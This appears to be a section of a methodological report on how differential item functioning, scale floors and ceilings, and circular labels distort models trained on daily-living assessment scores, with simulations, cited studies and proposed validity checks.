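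Wæhrens, Kottorp and Nielsen (2021), in *Measuring self-reported ability to perform activities of daily living*, analysed 2,098 Danes with chronic conditions who had rated how well they performed everyday tasks. At the same overall ability, men found combing their hair and weekly shopping easier than women did, and women found light cleaning easier. The researchers calculated each person's ability with shared item difficulties and again with separate ones for men and women, and found no significant differences between the results.

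Their test is lenient, however, because it only checks whether the change exceeds the uncertainty in one person's result. A smaller change could still affect every man in the same direction. People can also answer in the interview that a task is not relevant to their lives, which may have kept some DIF like that in the cooking example out of the data.

In *Examination of the Measurement Equivalence of the Functional Assessment in Acute Care*, Teresi, Ocepek-Welikson and colleagues tested 111 questions about mobility on 2,216 American hospital patients. They found marked differential item functioning (DIF) in 20 items, five of them about stairs. For instance, climbing stairs without a handrail was harder for women than for men with the same mobility, and harder for people aged 65 or over than for younger people with the same mobility. DIF had a minimal effect on the whole scale.

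### How much DIF the Barthel index and the FIM can absorb

Caronni and Scarano used simulations to find how much DIF it takes to distort a total score. They gave two groups of 1,000 simulated patients the same average ability but made one or more items harder for the second group. For each total score, they compared the ability it implied in the two groups. Following custom, they treated a difference of more than 0.5 logits as substantial. A logit is the unit of θ in the Rasch model, and a difference of 1 logit multiplies the odds of managing a task by about 2.7.

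The table shows results for the 13 motor items of the FIM.

| Simulated DIF | Largest difference in implied ability |
|---|---|
| 1.5 logits in eating, the easiest item | Almost 0.5 logits |
| 1.5 logits in grooming | Under 0.25 logits |
| 1.5 logits in both eating and bowel control | About 0.75 logits |
| 4 logits in all, spread over items of medium difficulty | Under 0.5 logits |

The effect depended on the total amount of DIF, not on how many items shared it. DIF in items at the ends of the difficulty range distorted scores most, mainly for people at the same end. DIF in eating, for example, distorted the scores of the most dependent patients. The Barthel index was less robust, and DIF of 1 logit in feeding caused a substantial difference.

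These results also explain why studies of real patients can find DIF in many items and still report that it hardly matters. In one study that Caronni and Scarano cite, 9 of the 13 motor items worked differently for people with spinal cord injuries than for other neurological patients, but the researchers judged the effect on the total score clinically harmless.

A difference of half a logit may still be too large at a cut-off. If patients' true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 logits, half a logit is a quarter of a standard deviation, or 2.5 points in the running example. If a group's scores are 2.5 points too low, a member whose true need is 62 has a 0.54 probability of scoring below the cut-off of 60, up from 0.34.

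The simulations assumed that the items otherwise fit the Rasch model perfectly, which real FIM items often don't. When several items had DIF, it was always the same size and in the same direction. Caronni and Scarano themselves doubt whether anyone could trust a questionnaire in which half the items favour the same group. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated a similar case, a political attitude scale with DIF in four of its eight items. Average scores gave clearly biased group differences when the DIF was moderate or large. A model that used the other four items as anchors avoided the bias, but this requires knowing which four items are free of DIF.

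The effect of a faulty item also depends on how the scale combines its items. One faulty item has a limited effect on a sum of 13 ratings, but on the interRAI hierarchy scale a single rating can move a person up or down a level, as the toilet item did for Mr. D. Findings about the FIM total therefore don't show that a faulty item would have little effect on a hierarchy score.

### From a biased score to a biased prediction

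Suppose that in the running example, members of one group score 4 points too low for their level of need. A member whose true need is 62 then scores below the cut-off of 60 unless her random error is at least +2, so her probability of missing the cut-off rises from 0.34 to 0.66. Among 1,000 members, about 159 should qualify, and the bias raises the number of them who miss out from 35 to 71.

Now the agency trains a model on these scores. If the inputs identify the group, the model's best prediction for a member is

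predicted score = expected need, given her records − 4.

The inputs can indicate a person's group even without a column for it. Prescriptions can show whether someone is a man or a woman, and an address or a request for an interpreter might show what language they speak.

The next table assumes that both groups have the same distribution of need and the model explains half the variance in true need, as it did in an earlier example. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

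| Check | Other clients | Affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error against recorded scores | 0 | 0 |
| Typical error against recorded scores | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Share of people predicted to score 60 or more who did | 64% | 61% |
| Average error against true need | 0 | −4 |
| Share of people with a true need of 60 or more whom the model identifies | 33% | 12% |

The agency can calculate only the first three rows, and their values are almost the same for both groups. Yet the model identifies an eighth of the clients with high needs in the affected group, compared with a third of those in the other group. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs passed the same kind of check.

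Some checks against recorded scores would show a gap between the groups. Among people who scored 60 or more, the model identifies 14% of the affected group and 27% of other clients. But a similar gap would appear for any group that truly had lower needs, because fewer of its members would be far above the cut-off. The analyst couldn't tell from the gap whether the group needs less help or the scores are wrong.

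Checking predictions against recorded scores can even suggest bias in the wrong direction. Suppose the scores understate need by 4 points for half of the clients, but the inputs don't reveal who those clients are. The model then predicts 2 points below actual need for everyone. Compared with recorded scores, its predictions are on average 2 points too high for the affected group and 2 points too low for the others. An auditor would conclude that the model favours the affected group. If the analyst "corrected" this by adding group membership to the inputs, predictions for the affected group would fall to 4 points below actual need.

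### What fairness research checks

Machine learning researchers know this problem as label bias but seldom trace it to particular items. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that many fairness measures, including calibration and equal false positive rates, assume that the labels faithfully represent what the model is meant to predict. Researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure how much.

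*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) describes an algorithm that tries to correct the labels themselves, changing them to reduce the difference in how often each group gets a favourable outcome. On synthetic data, 86.7% of its corrections were right, compared with 71.9% for a simpler model. This approach suits settings where groups should have similar outcomes, but need for care differs between some groups. An 85-year-old is more likely to need help than a 65-year-old, so evening out their scores would erase a real difference.

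*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes tests for differences between groups in how items work (measurement invariance) from tests for differences in how well scores predict an outcome (predictive bias). *Preserving Human Judgment in AI-Enabled Education* also separates comparable measurement from fair predictions and concludes that "neither establishes the other." An agency's assessment could work identically for everyone while the model that predicts it performs poorly for people with few medical records. A model could also make accurate, well-calibrated predictions of a biased assessment.

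No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much of the DIF in a care instrument carries over into a model trained on its scores. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* recommends testing both the items and the scoring algorithm for group differences, but this is guidance rather than an experimental result. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict, from the wording of school test questions, which ones would show DIF. This might help an instrument's designers spot suspect items, but it doesn't show what happens to a model trained on the scores.

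The closest recent experiment, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), studied models that learn to outline parts of medical images from human annotations when annotation errors are concentrated in one subgroup. Its audit could detect which subgroup had more errors, and the direction of those errors, without a set of correct labels. But the audit works best when the bias is moderate and affects only some of the subgroup's labels. DIF that lowers every member's score by 4 points would be a much harder case, because the group would have few correct labels to contrast with the wrong ones. The paper presents its results as signs of possible bias rather than estimates of the true error rate, and recommends confirming them with a small set of clean labels.

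### When DIF that cancelled out comes back

DIF can cancel out in a total score when some items overstate a group's need and others understate it. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, researchers found that some items were easier for English-speaking patients and others for Spanish-speaking patients, but the total score was virtually unbiased.

The balance holds only for that particular total. If a model gives item k the weight wₖ, and the item overstates a group's need by δₖ points, the bias in the weighted sum is

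w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

Suppose that at the same level of need, men's ratings are 1 point too high for meals and 1 point too low for bathing. The errors cancel in a plain total, where each item has a weight of 1. A model that gives meals a weight of 2 and bathing a weight of 0.5 will overstate men's need by 1.5 points, and one that uses only the bathing item will understate it by 1 point. Training chooses the weights that best predict the target, so the errors may no longer cancel. Decision trees have the same problem when they split people on a single rating.

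Shortening the scale can also upset the balance. LaPlante's results suggest that a model trained only on basic tasks would bring back the age bias that the broader scale had cancelled. Teresi and colleagues advise leaving the items with the most DIF out of short forms, even though those items hardly affect the full set. Their items are from an adaptive test, in which each patient answers only some of them, so a faulty item has fewer others to dilute its effect.

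Whether to include group membership in a model's inputs depends on whether the differential item functioning (DIF) is in the inputs or the target. If the items are inputs and the target is a sound measure of need, a model that is given gender can learn to subtract the 1.5 points that DIF adds to men's scores, and leaving gender out would preserve the error. If the DIF is in the target, including gender lets the model reproduce it. The common advice to remove group membership can therefore reduce bias when the DIF is in the target but preserve it when the DIF is in the inputs.

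If the target is biased, the agency can correct the scores before training, either with a measurement model that has group-specific parameters or with the split-item procedure that Caronni and Scarano describe. To split the meals item, the analyst replaces it with two items, one that counts only for men and one only for women, and estimates a separate difficulty for each. Men and women with the same ratings can then get different estimates of need. Splitting removes the error only if the remaining items work the same way for both groups. It also lowers the estimated need of a widower who can't cook, so the agency has to decide first whether his missing cooking skills are an error in the score or something he needs help with.

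## What a model learns where the scale runs out

Splitting the meals item doesn't distinguish between people who can do every task on the list. They all get the best possible score, whether they can only just climb into the bath or can run a marathon. Most people who live at home get that score on scales of basic tasks, so a model trained on their scores has the same target for all of them.

### Which end is the floor

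The most able people collect at the ceiling of a scale if high scores mean ability, as in the Barthel index, and at the floor if high scores mean need, as in the running example.

Some researchers call the able end of a scale the "ceiling" and the disabled end the "floor", whichever way the scale is scored. High scores on the Health Assessment Questionnaire (HAQ) mean disability, yet *Improved responsiveness and reduced sample size requirements of PROMIS physical function scales* places the more than 20% of rheumatoid arthritis patients who scored zero at the "ceiling", with over 50% expected there in studies of healthy ageing. "Able end" and "disabled end" are safer terms.

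By a common rule of thumb, a scale has a floor or ceiling effect when more than 15% of people get the lowest or highest score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this rule to the FIM. The share depends on who takes the test as well as on the scale. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the clinimetric properties* reports results for the physical function part of the SF-36 health survey, where higher scores mean greater ability. Across several studies of patients after intensive care, 6% to 32% had the lowest score and 9% to 38% had the highest.

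### Too easy for people at home

Scales of basic tasks suit hospitals and care homes, where staff need to know who can eat or use the toilet alone. Most people who live at home can do both. *Performance of the Physical Functioning Activities of Daily Living Scale* (Hays and Elliott, 2024) analysed answers from 287,476 members of American Medicare health plans, 37% of those invited. The eight-item scale runs from 0 to 16, with higher scores indicating greater ability. Of the respondents, 94% had no difficulty eating and 81% had no difficulty bathing, but only 32% could climb several flights of stairs without limitation.

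The stairs item and another on moderate activities, such as vacuuming, greatly reduce the share of people who get the top score. That share was 26% with them, compared with 65% in an earlier Medicare sample on a scale with only the six basic items. Even the longer scale stops not far above the average. Its hardest distinction, between "limited a little" and "not limited at all" on the stairs, lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If physical function follows a normal curve, 29% of people are beyond that point. The scale's reliability reached 0.80 only for people between about three standard deviations below the mean and slightly above it.

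The Dutch survey that found DIF by gender and age had a similar problem. Its 15-item scale counts limitations in basic and instrumental tasks, so high scores mean disability. *Rasch analysis reveals comparative analyses of activities of daily living/instrumental activities* (Lutomski, Krabbe and colleagues, 2016) found that the items did not match the level of ability of most people living at home. Eating was the easiest activity and household tasks the hardest, both at home and in residential care, but the difficulty of some items differed between the two settings, so the same total can stand for different levels of disability.

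The conference abstract *Rasch analysis reveals combining ADL/IADL summary scores from different residential settings* advises against combining totals from the two settings without an adjustment. An agency that wants a large training set might combine them unadjusted. Adding the setting to the model's inputs would not solve the problem, because the model would then learn how the scale behaves in each setting along with how much help people there need.

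### Too hard for the most disabled

At the other end of the scale, a questionnaire for the general population can lack items easy enough for severely disabled people. If its easiest item is about washing, a person who can't wash gets the worst score whether or not she can turn over in bed. In *Development and assessment of floor and ceiling items*, Bruce, Fries and colleagues (2013) report that existing questionnaires, including the HAQ, did not properly assess people in institutions or with severe disabilities. They wrote easier items for these people, such as squeezing another person's hand.

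For an agency that funds care, bunching at the disabled end is usually the more serious problem, because people who can do nothing on the list may need very different amounts of care, and their packages are the most expensive. People who can manage everything on the list probably need no help today, even if some are much fitter than others.

### A high alpha from a scale that separates few people

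Cronbach's alpha can be high even when a scale hardly distinguishes between people. Buz and Cortés-Rodríguez (2016) show this in *Measurement of the severity of disability in community-dwelling adults and older adults*, using data from SHARE, a survey of people aged 50 or over in 16 European countries. Each item records a difficulty, so high scores mean disability. The table compares alpha with the reliability estimated from a Rasch model.

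| Items | People with the lowest or highest score | Cronbach's alpha | Rasch reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 basic tasks | 91% | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 7 instrumental tasks | 84.6% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 10 mobility tasks | 49.4% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All 23 | 48.5% | 0.90 | 0.74 |

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90 out of 100 people have no difficulty with six tasks, and each of the other 10 has difficulty with three of them. Which three varies from person to person, and each task is difficult for five people. Alpha is then 0.78, the same as for the basic tasks in SHARE, although the only scores are 0 and 3. The items are correlated because the 10 people each have several difficulties and everyone else has none, so alpha gives no information about differences among the 90.

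Buz and Cortés-Rodríguez conclude that having at least one difficulty is a reasonable cut-off between disabled and non-disabled people, but that the data don't support further cut-offs on the basic or instrumental scales. An analyst could therefore train a model to predict whether someone has any difficulty with basic tasks, but should be wary of using the number of difficulties as a measure of severity.

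### Training on scores that stop at 45

Suppose that in the running example, the scale has no items that separate people below 45. Anyone who would have scored lower gets 45:

recorded score = the larger of the observed score and 45.

Now 33% of people receive a score of 45. The mean score rises from 50 to 52.4, and the standard deviation falls from 11.2 to 8.1. The people who score 45 still differ in true need, which averages 40 with a standard deviation of 6.5.

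An analyst then trains a model whose inputs explain half the variance in true need, as in earlier examples. The table compares a straight-line regression with a flexible model that learns the average recorded score at every level of expected need.

| Expected need, given a person's records | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38.9 | 45.1 |
| 40 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| 50 | 52.4 | 51.5 |
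| 60 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| 70 | 65.9 | 70.0 |

If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the slope of the straight line shrinks in proportion to the share of people above the limit. Here that share is 67%, so each extra point of expected need adds only 0.67 points to the prediction. As a result, the model also underpredicts high needs, even though the scale measures them well. People whose records point to a need of 70 get a prediction of 65.9. The share of people with a prediction of 60 or more falls from 7.9% to 5.5%, so the agency misses some people with high needs.

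The flexible model avoids this error but barely separates people near the limit. It still places someone with an expected need of 40 slightly above someone at 30, because the first person is more likely to score above 45. This order is right only if the characteristics that matter above the limit also matter below it. Suppose that grip strength separates people at 30 from people at 40 but hardly affects who scores above 45. The model would then give grip strength almost no weight, and its ranking of people below 45 would be largely guesswork. The agency could not check that ranking, because their recorded scores are all tied.

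Accuracy is usually measured against recorded scores, and by that measure the flexible model appears most accurate for the people whose needs it estimates worst. For people with an expected need of 40, its typical error is 3.4 points against recorded scores but 9.6 against true need. For people with an expected need of 60, the errors are 8.3 and 7.1 points.

When more people score at the end of the scale, a model can look accurate without learning anything. On SHARE's six basic tasks, a model that predicted no difficulties for everyone would get about nine in ten scores exactly right. The AUC for "any difficulty" doesn't test how well a model ranks people who have no difficulties, because it only compares them with people who have at least one.

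How much this matters depends on the decision. An agency that gives high support at 60 is little affected if a flexible model confuses needs of 30 and 40. But it has to tell those levels apart if it wants to offer exercise classes to people who are starting to lose strength.

### Decline that the records miss

Suppose a woman's need rises from 30 to 44 over three years, then to 50 in the fourth. Leaving random error aside, her score stays at 45 for the first three years and rises to 50 in the fourth. Her need has risen by 20 points, but her score by only 5. A model trained on these records would learn to treat her new prescriptions and slower walking in those first three years as signs of stability.

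Changes like this could be missing from many older people's records. In *Residential area characteristics and disabilities among Dutch community-dwelling older adults*, where higher scores mean more disability, 56.8% of people reported no disabilities at either of two interviews, and another 9.6% reported none at the first but some at the second. A model that predicted no change for everyone who started at zero would be correct for about 86% of them. But according to the study, people who score zero vary in how close they are to having a disability.

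The same thing happens at the disabled end. Carpenter, Hastie and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring change in activities of daily living in nursing home residents*, followed American residents with dementia on the interRAI long form, where high scores mean dependence. Over six months, the average total rose by 1.78 points among residents with moderate dementia and 1.70 among those with severe dementia. The individual items changed differently:

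| Item | Residents who declined, moderate dementia | Residents who declined, severe dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Personal hygiene | 26.8% | 20.2% |
| Dressing | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Eating | 28.5% | 38.2% |

At the start, 89% of the residents with severe dementia already needed extensive or total help with dressing, so few could decline much further on that item. A model trained to predict decline in dressing could wrongly learn that severe dementia protects people from it. The total score still showed decline because it included eating, an ability people tend to lose later.

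Replacing the scale with diagnosis codes creates a similar blind spot. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) describes a model meant to alert doctors to functional decline in time to prevent it. The model's target comes from diagnosis codes. The paper acknowledges that these codes show that someone has recognised and documented a decline, and that they do not measure function. A patient whose doctor hasn't noticed a decline therefore counts as not having declined. The paper suggests testing the model against objective measures such as walking speed.

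### Remedies and their assumptions

Analysts can change the statistical model, the way they score the items, or the items themselves.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Effect on people at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Censored (Tobit) regression | True levels continue past the limit along a known curve | Predictions can go past the limit |
| Two-part model | The limit is a real value, such as zero hours of help | The model treats them as truly alike |
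| Item response scores | The items reflect one construct and their difficulties are right | They share one score, with a large margin of error |
| Harder or easier items, or an adaptive test | People can answer the new questions accurately | New answers can separate them |

**Censored regression.** A Tobit model treats a score at the limit as incomplete information, so a recorded 45 means "45 or less". Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, explain how the model uses two kinds of likelihood. For a score above the limit, it uses the normal density, as ordinary regression does. For a score at the limit, it uses the probability of falling there or below:

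P(score ≤ 45) = Φ((45 − m) / σ),

where m is the person's expected score, σ is the spread of scores around it and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, σ is 8.7. Someone with an expected score of 30 has a 96% probability of getting a 45, so her record fits the model well. Ordinary regression would count it as a miss of 15 points. Because the example meets the Tobit model's assumptions, the model would recover the correct slope and the mean of 50.

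Wang and Li tested the method on simulated scores from before and after a treatment. With 100 people and equal spread at both times, ignoring a ceiling that affected 10% of the first scores made a medium-sized improvement look 15% too small. When the ceiling affected 30% of the first scores, the improvement looked 39% too small. The Tobit estimates were within about 4% of the true value, but the simulated scores were normally distributed, as the method requires.

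The correction can also change a conclusion about real people. On a word-recall test, 33% of 96 young adults had a perfect score on one occasion and 42% on the next. The average improvement was 0.18 words in the raw scores and 0.38 in the Tobit model, and only the Tobit estimate was statistically significant. *The NHV Rehabilitation Services Program Improves Long-Term Physical Functioning in Survivors* also used a Tobit model, for earthquake survivors' scores on the Barthel index, where high scores mean independence. Some groups started with higher scores, which left them less room to improve on the scale.

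The main weakness of Tobit models is that scores above 45 can't show how need is distributed below 45. If everyone recorded at 45 had a need of about 43, a model that assumed a normal curve would place some of them at 30. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) criticises Tobit models for needing such strong assumptions about the distribution.

More flexible versions relax some assumptions. *Type I Tobit Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Censored Outcome Regression* (2022) combines the Tobit idea with many small decision trees. On one simulated dataset with normal errors, its error was 0.069, compared with 0.140 for an ordinary Tobit model and 0.165 for similar trees that ignored the limit. On another dataset with skewed errors, the trees that ignored the limit did better (0.058 against 0.077). *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) tested several ways to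 train neural networks on cut-off values, and all of them worked best when the fewest values were cut off.

**Two-part models** suit a pile of real values. For instance, one part predicts whether a person receives any home care, and the other predicts how many hours recipients get. Nobody receives fewer than zero hours, so it would make little sense to estimate how far below zero someone is.

For an assessment score, the choice between a two-part model and a Tobit model depends on the construct, and the scores look the same either way. If an agency wants to know how many basic tasks a person needs help with, zero is a complete answer and a two-part model is suitable. A Tobit model fits better if the agency wants to know how close she is to needing help, because people who score zero can differ widely in that respect.

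A point near the end of a scale often represents a larger difference than a point in the middle. Buz and Cortés-Rodríguez used a Rasch model, which is an item response model, to convert raw scores on the 23-item SHARE scale into measures from 0 to 100. The step from one difficulty to two was worth 8 points, and the step from 15 to 16 was worth 2. The converted scores better distinguished people with various illnesses from those without them, mainly because they widened differences at the able end.

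The conversion doesn't separate people with the same raw score. Everyone with no difficulties still gets 0, where the standard error is 1.88 logits, compared with 0.55 in the middle of the scale. The conversion also keeps people with different raw scores in the same order, so it adds little if an agency only wants a ranking.

This helps to explain a disagreement among researchers. In simulations of longitudinal studies, *Why item response theory should be used for longitudinal questionnaire data analysis* found that total scores gave biased estimates of how much people vary, especially under extreme conditions, and that item response methods did better. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* found that total scores often correlated with the latent variable as well as item response estimates did, or better. These findings can both hold because total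 scores can put people in nearly the right order and still misstate how far apart they are.

**New items and adaptive tests.** Only this remedy collects new information about people at the limits of the scale. In an adaptive test, each answer determines the next question, so a fit person soon gets hard questions and a very disabled person gets easy ones. Bruce and colleagues compare instruments by the range of ability over which their reliability is 0.90, in standard deviations from the average. A fixed 10-item form covered −2.9 to 0.2, while a 10-item adaptive test covered −4.5 to 1.2. A fixed 20-item form reached as low as the adaptive test but no higher than the fixed 10-item form.

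Harder questions may ask about tasks outside people's daily lives, such as walking a quarter of a mile when they haven't tried it for years, and *Calibrating ADL-IADL scales to improve measurement accuracy* warns that people may answer these inaccurately. Timing someone on a physical task avoids some of this guesswork. According to *Physical performance tasks were linked to the PROMIS physical function metric*, researchers can add new items to a bank calibrated with item response theory without changing its scale, so new scores remain comparable with old ones.

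An agency can't add questions to assessments from five years ago. If two women both scored 45 and have the same diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, but one has a true need of 30 and the other of 44, any model trained on those records will give them the same prediction. A Tobit model might lower both predictions to 40, which is a better estimate of their average need but still doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the women harder questions or watch them climb the stairs.

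## How validity should be checked

Most developers test a model on held-out data, which are records kept back from training. Good results show that the model has done more than memorize past answers. But the held-out targets come from the same assessors, bills or rules as the training targets, so they contain the same errors about need. In the extreme case, a model can predict held-out targets almost perfectly without having learned anything about the people in its data.

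### When the inputs already contain the answer

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied such a case in intensive care, where doctors use the SOFA score to describe how badly a patient's organs are failing. The liver part of the score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A level of up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gives 0 points, a higher level of up to 1.9 gives 1 point, and so on, with a maximum of 4 points for a level above 11.9. Researchers often calculate such scores automatically from patients' records, then train a model to predict them from the same records.

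The team used data from 620 patients in a German surgical intensive care unit. They first fitted an additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds them up. With four blood measurements other than bilirubin, the model explained 26% of the variation in liver scores. When they added bilirubin, it explained 100%. The bilirubin curve was a staircase with steps at the thresholds in the score's definition, and the other four curves went flat.

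A neural network with 43 inputs correctly predicted 97% of held-out liver scores. When the researchers hid bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted 0 nearly every time and its accuracy fell to 76%, which is about the share of scores that were 0. The network had learned the score's known definition, which is based on bilirubin.

A care agency could easily do the same. If it trains a model to predict the 82-year-old woman's total from her ratings for washing, dressing and walking, the model will learn to add three numbers. It will pass any held-out test but be useless for people nobody has visited, because they have no ratings. Using last year's ratings as inputs causes a milder form of the problem, since many people's ratings hardly change.

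Using bilirubin to diagnose liver failure is fine, but using it both to define the target and to predict it is a problem. Hagmann and colleagues detect this in two steps. They look for the simplest additive model that reproduces the target almost perfectly, then add the other promising inputs and check whether their curves become flat. The method also works on a trained model, with its predictions in place of the target.

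The method finds whatever determines the target in a particular dataset, which may be only part of the target's definition. Sepsis, for example, requires both an infection and failing organs, but the method picked out only infection. Of the 28,122 records with an infection, only 522 had an organ score too low to qualify as sepsis, so infection alone almost determined which records qualified.

Hagmann and colleagues suggest either keeping the measurements that define the target out of the inputs, or predicting future measurements and then applying the definition to them. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), instead proposes a target based on clinicians' judgement of who has sepsis. Only this third remedy uses information from outside the definition.

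### Six checks

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues adapt ideas from the social sciences to help decide whether to use a predictive algorithm at all. They treat validity as a precondition for fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model is fair without knowing what it predicts. They look for three kinds of mismatch: a target that differs from the outcome of interest, inputs with no plausible link to that outcome, and training data from a different population.

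In the five-part protocol from Coston and colleagues, developers describe the decision, answer questions about construct, internal and external validity, and weigh their answers against other considerations such as efficiency. One question is what they would ask an oracle who could answer anything about the future. In home care, they might ask whether a woman will go without a wash or a meal next month if the agency gives her no help. The developers then list the outcomes they have data on and say for whom each is likely to differ from the oracle's answer. In child welfare, a hotline worker wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but the records show whether someone rings the hotline about the child again, which is more likely for poor families at any given level of risk. The protocol is an outline, and Coston and colleagues leave the detailed questions to later work with practitioners.

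*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is joint guidance from the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). Like Messick, the 2014 edition ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of scores. The evidence can come from a test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the items relate to each other, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Anyone who uses a test in a new way has to supply evidence for that use, so a care agency that trains a model on FIM scores can't rely on the FIM's own validation.

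In 2026, AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on a revision of the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to cover machine learning and automation.

The two approaches overlap enough to give a sequence of six checks for a model that predicts need:

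| Check | Data it needs | What failure looks like | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A written definition of need and people who know the work | No item or input concerns nights or memory | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Understanding | Interviews with assessors and clients about real ratings | One assessor rates what a man does, another what he could do | How far this shifts scores overall |
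| Independent measures | A second measure of the same people, with different sources of error | The model and the measure put people in a different order | Which of the two is wrong |
| Separation | Records of things the model should not predict, such as region | Predictions match region better than need | Whether the model predicts need |
| Groups and levels | An independent measure for enough people in each group and at each level | Predictions are 4 points too low for one group | Why they are too low |
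| Effects | A comparison with offices that don't use the model | Clients go without help as often as before | Whether the score or its use is at fault |

### Coverage when there are no items

An agency can check an instrument's coverage by comparing its items with a list of what need includes, but a model that reads case notes has no items to compare. Low, Mair and colleagues, in *Text Psychometrics*, propose a substitute in which clinicians list words and phrases that plainly express a problem, such as "anorexia" for eating concerns, and researchers count how many of them a model detects.

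They tried this on conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Counsellors had labelled each conversation with the issues it covered, such as grief, bullying or self-harm. For each of 13 issues, the researchers tested whether a model could distinguish conversations about that issue from other conversations.

| Method | Average AUC | Obvious phrases detected | Range across issues |
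|---|---|---|---|
| General word list, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% | 40–96% |
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% | 16–79% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Language model (Gemma 7B) | 0.82 | 91% | 50–100% |
| Smaller language model (Gemma 2B) | 0.61 | 92% | 40–100% |

The first four methods have the same AUC, but one misses half of the phrases that clinicians consider obvious. Missing a phrase that is rare in the test conversations may barely change the AUC, even if the phrase matters a great deal to the person who uses it.

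The method that scored 100% compares each text with the clinicians' own list of phrases, so its score is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2B (last row) was the worst at sorting conversations but found 92% of the phrases. A model that answered yes to everything would find them all, so a care agency that tests a model with phrases such as "her daughter cuts up her food" should add some that do not indicate need, such as "her daughter cuts her hair".

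Low and colleagues also predicted which conversations would end with a supervisor calling the emergency services. They compared these with conversations in which people wished to die but had no plan, means or timeframe. Counsellors ask about each of these, and the people in the emergency group had all three. Mention of means was the strongest predictor, as expected when the two groups differ on it by definition, so the target is close to circular. The comparison also leaves out the people in between, about whom a supervisor would probably most want a second opinion.

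### What people say and what measurements find

People can interpret a question differently even when it covers the right topic. To check for this, researchers can sit in on assessments and ask assessors to explain each rating. After a few dozen interviews, researchers might find that some assessors rate a man as dressing alone even though his wife lays out his clothes in order, and that a tidy house leads assessors to give better ratings for washing.

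Comparing people's answers with measurements shows how much the two differ. Earp, Rossen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Machine Learning Methods to Identify Potential Construct Validity and Measurement Error*, made this comparison with data from NHANES, an American survey that interviews people about their health and then examines them. They used decision trees based on characteristics such as age, sex and insurance to find the groups whose answers differed most from the measurements.

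| Condition | Self-reported rate compared with measured rate | Groups with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.4 to 6.4 points too low | 1 |
| High blood pressure | From 9.5 points too low to 4.3 too high | 4 |
| High cholesterol | 0.6 to 8.0 points too high | 5 |
| Smoking | 1.3 to 25.3 points too low | 17 |

Excluding non-Hispanic Black respondents, whom the tree placed in a separate branch, the self-reported rate of high blood pressure was 8.8 percentage points too low among men aged 65 or over and 3.9 points too high among men aged 18 to 34. A model trained on these men's answers would understate the difference in rates between the older and younger men by almost 13 points.

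Some of the differences come from definitions rather than mistakes. The interview counted only people who smoke cigarettes every day, while the blood test detects nicotine from any source, including e-cigarettes. The cholesterol question asked whether a doctor had *ever* said it was high, so a woman who has since lowered hers by diet counts as overreporting. The figures are also net differences, so if ten people wrongly say yes and ten wrongly say no, the errors cancel and the reported rate is still right. Earp and colleagues did not weight the sample to match the population, so the sizes of the differences apply only to the people in the sample.

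In care, the equivalent would be to ask people whether they can climb the stairs and then watch them try. Any errors in the second measure must have different causes from errors in the first. Coston and colleagues warn that a comparison measure may share the limitations of the one it is supposed to check.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

A model's predictions can agree with need and agree even better with something else, such as region or past spending. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this concern into a statistical test. The test applies to models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In home care, the test would work like this:

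1. **Choose the proxies.** A permissible proxy is an imperfect but reasonable stand-in for need, such as an expert's finding that someone needs high support. An impermissible proxy is something the model should not be predicting, such as whether the person lives in a generous region.
2. **Calibrate the model for each proxy.** Using people set aside for this purpose, the analyst fits a curve that converts the model's output into a probability of each proxy. One woman's output might become a 70% chance of needing high support and a 55% chance of living in the generous region.
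3. **Calculate the losses on other people.** If both are true of her and the analyst uses squared error, her losses are (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 for need and (1 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.20 for region.
4. **Test the null hypothesis** that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible one. With one permissible proxy, the analyst ranks people's differences in loss by size and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and compares the impermissible proxy's average rank with the ranks that random shuffling produces.
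5. **Read the result.** If the data reject the null hypothesis, the model passes for that impermissible proxy. If they don't, the result is inconclusive.

Some correlation with region, the impermissible proxy, is acceptable because region and need may be related. The test is only whether the model predicts region at least as well as it predicts need.

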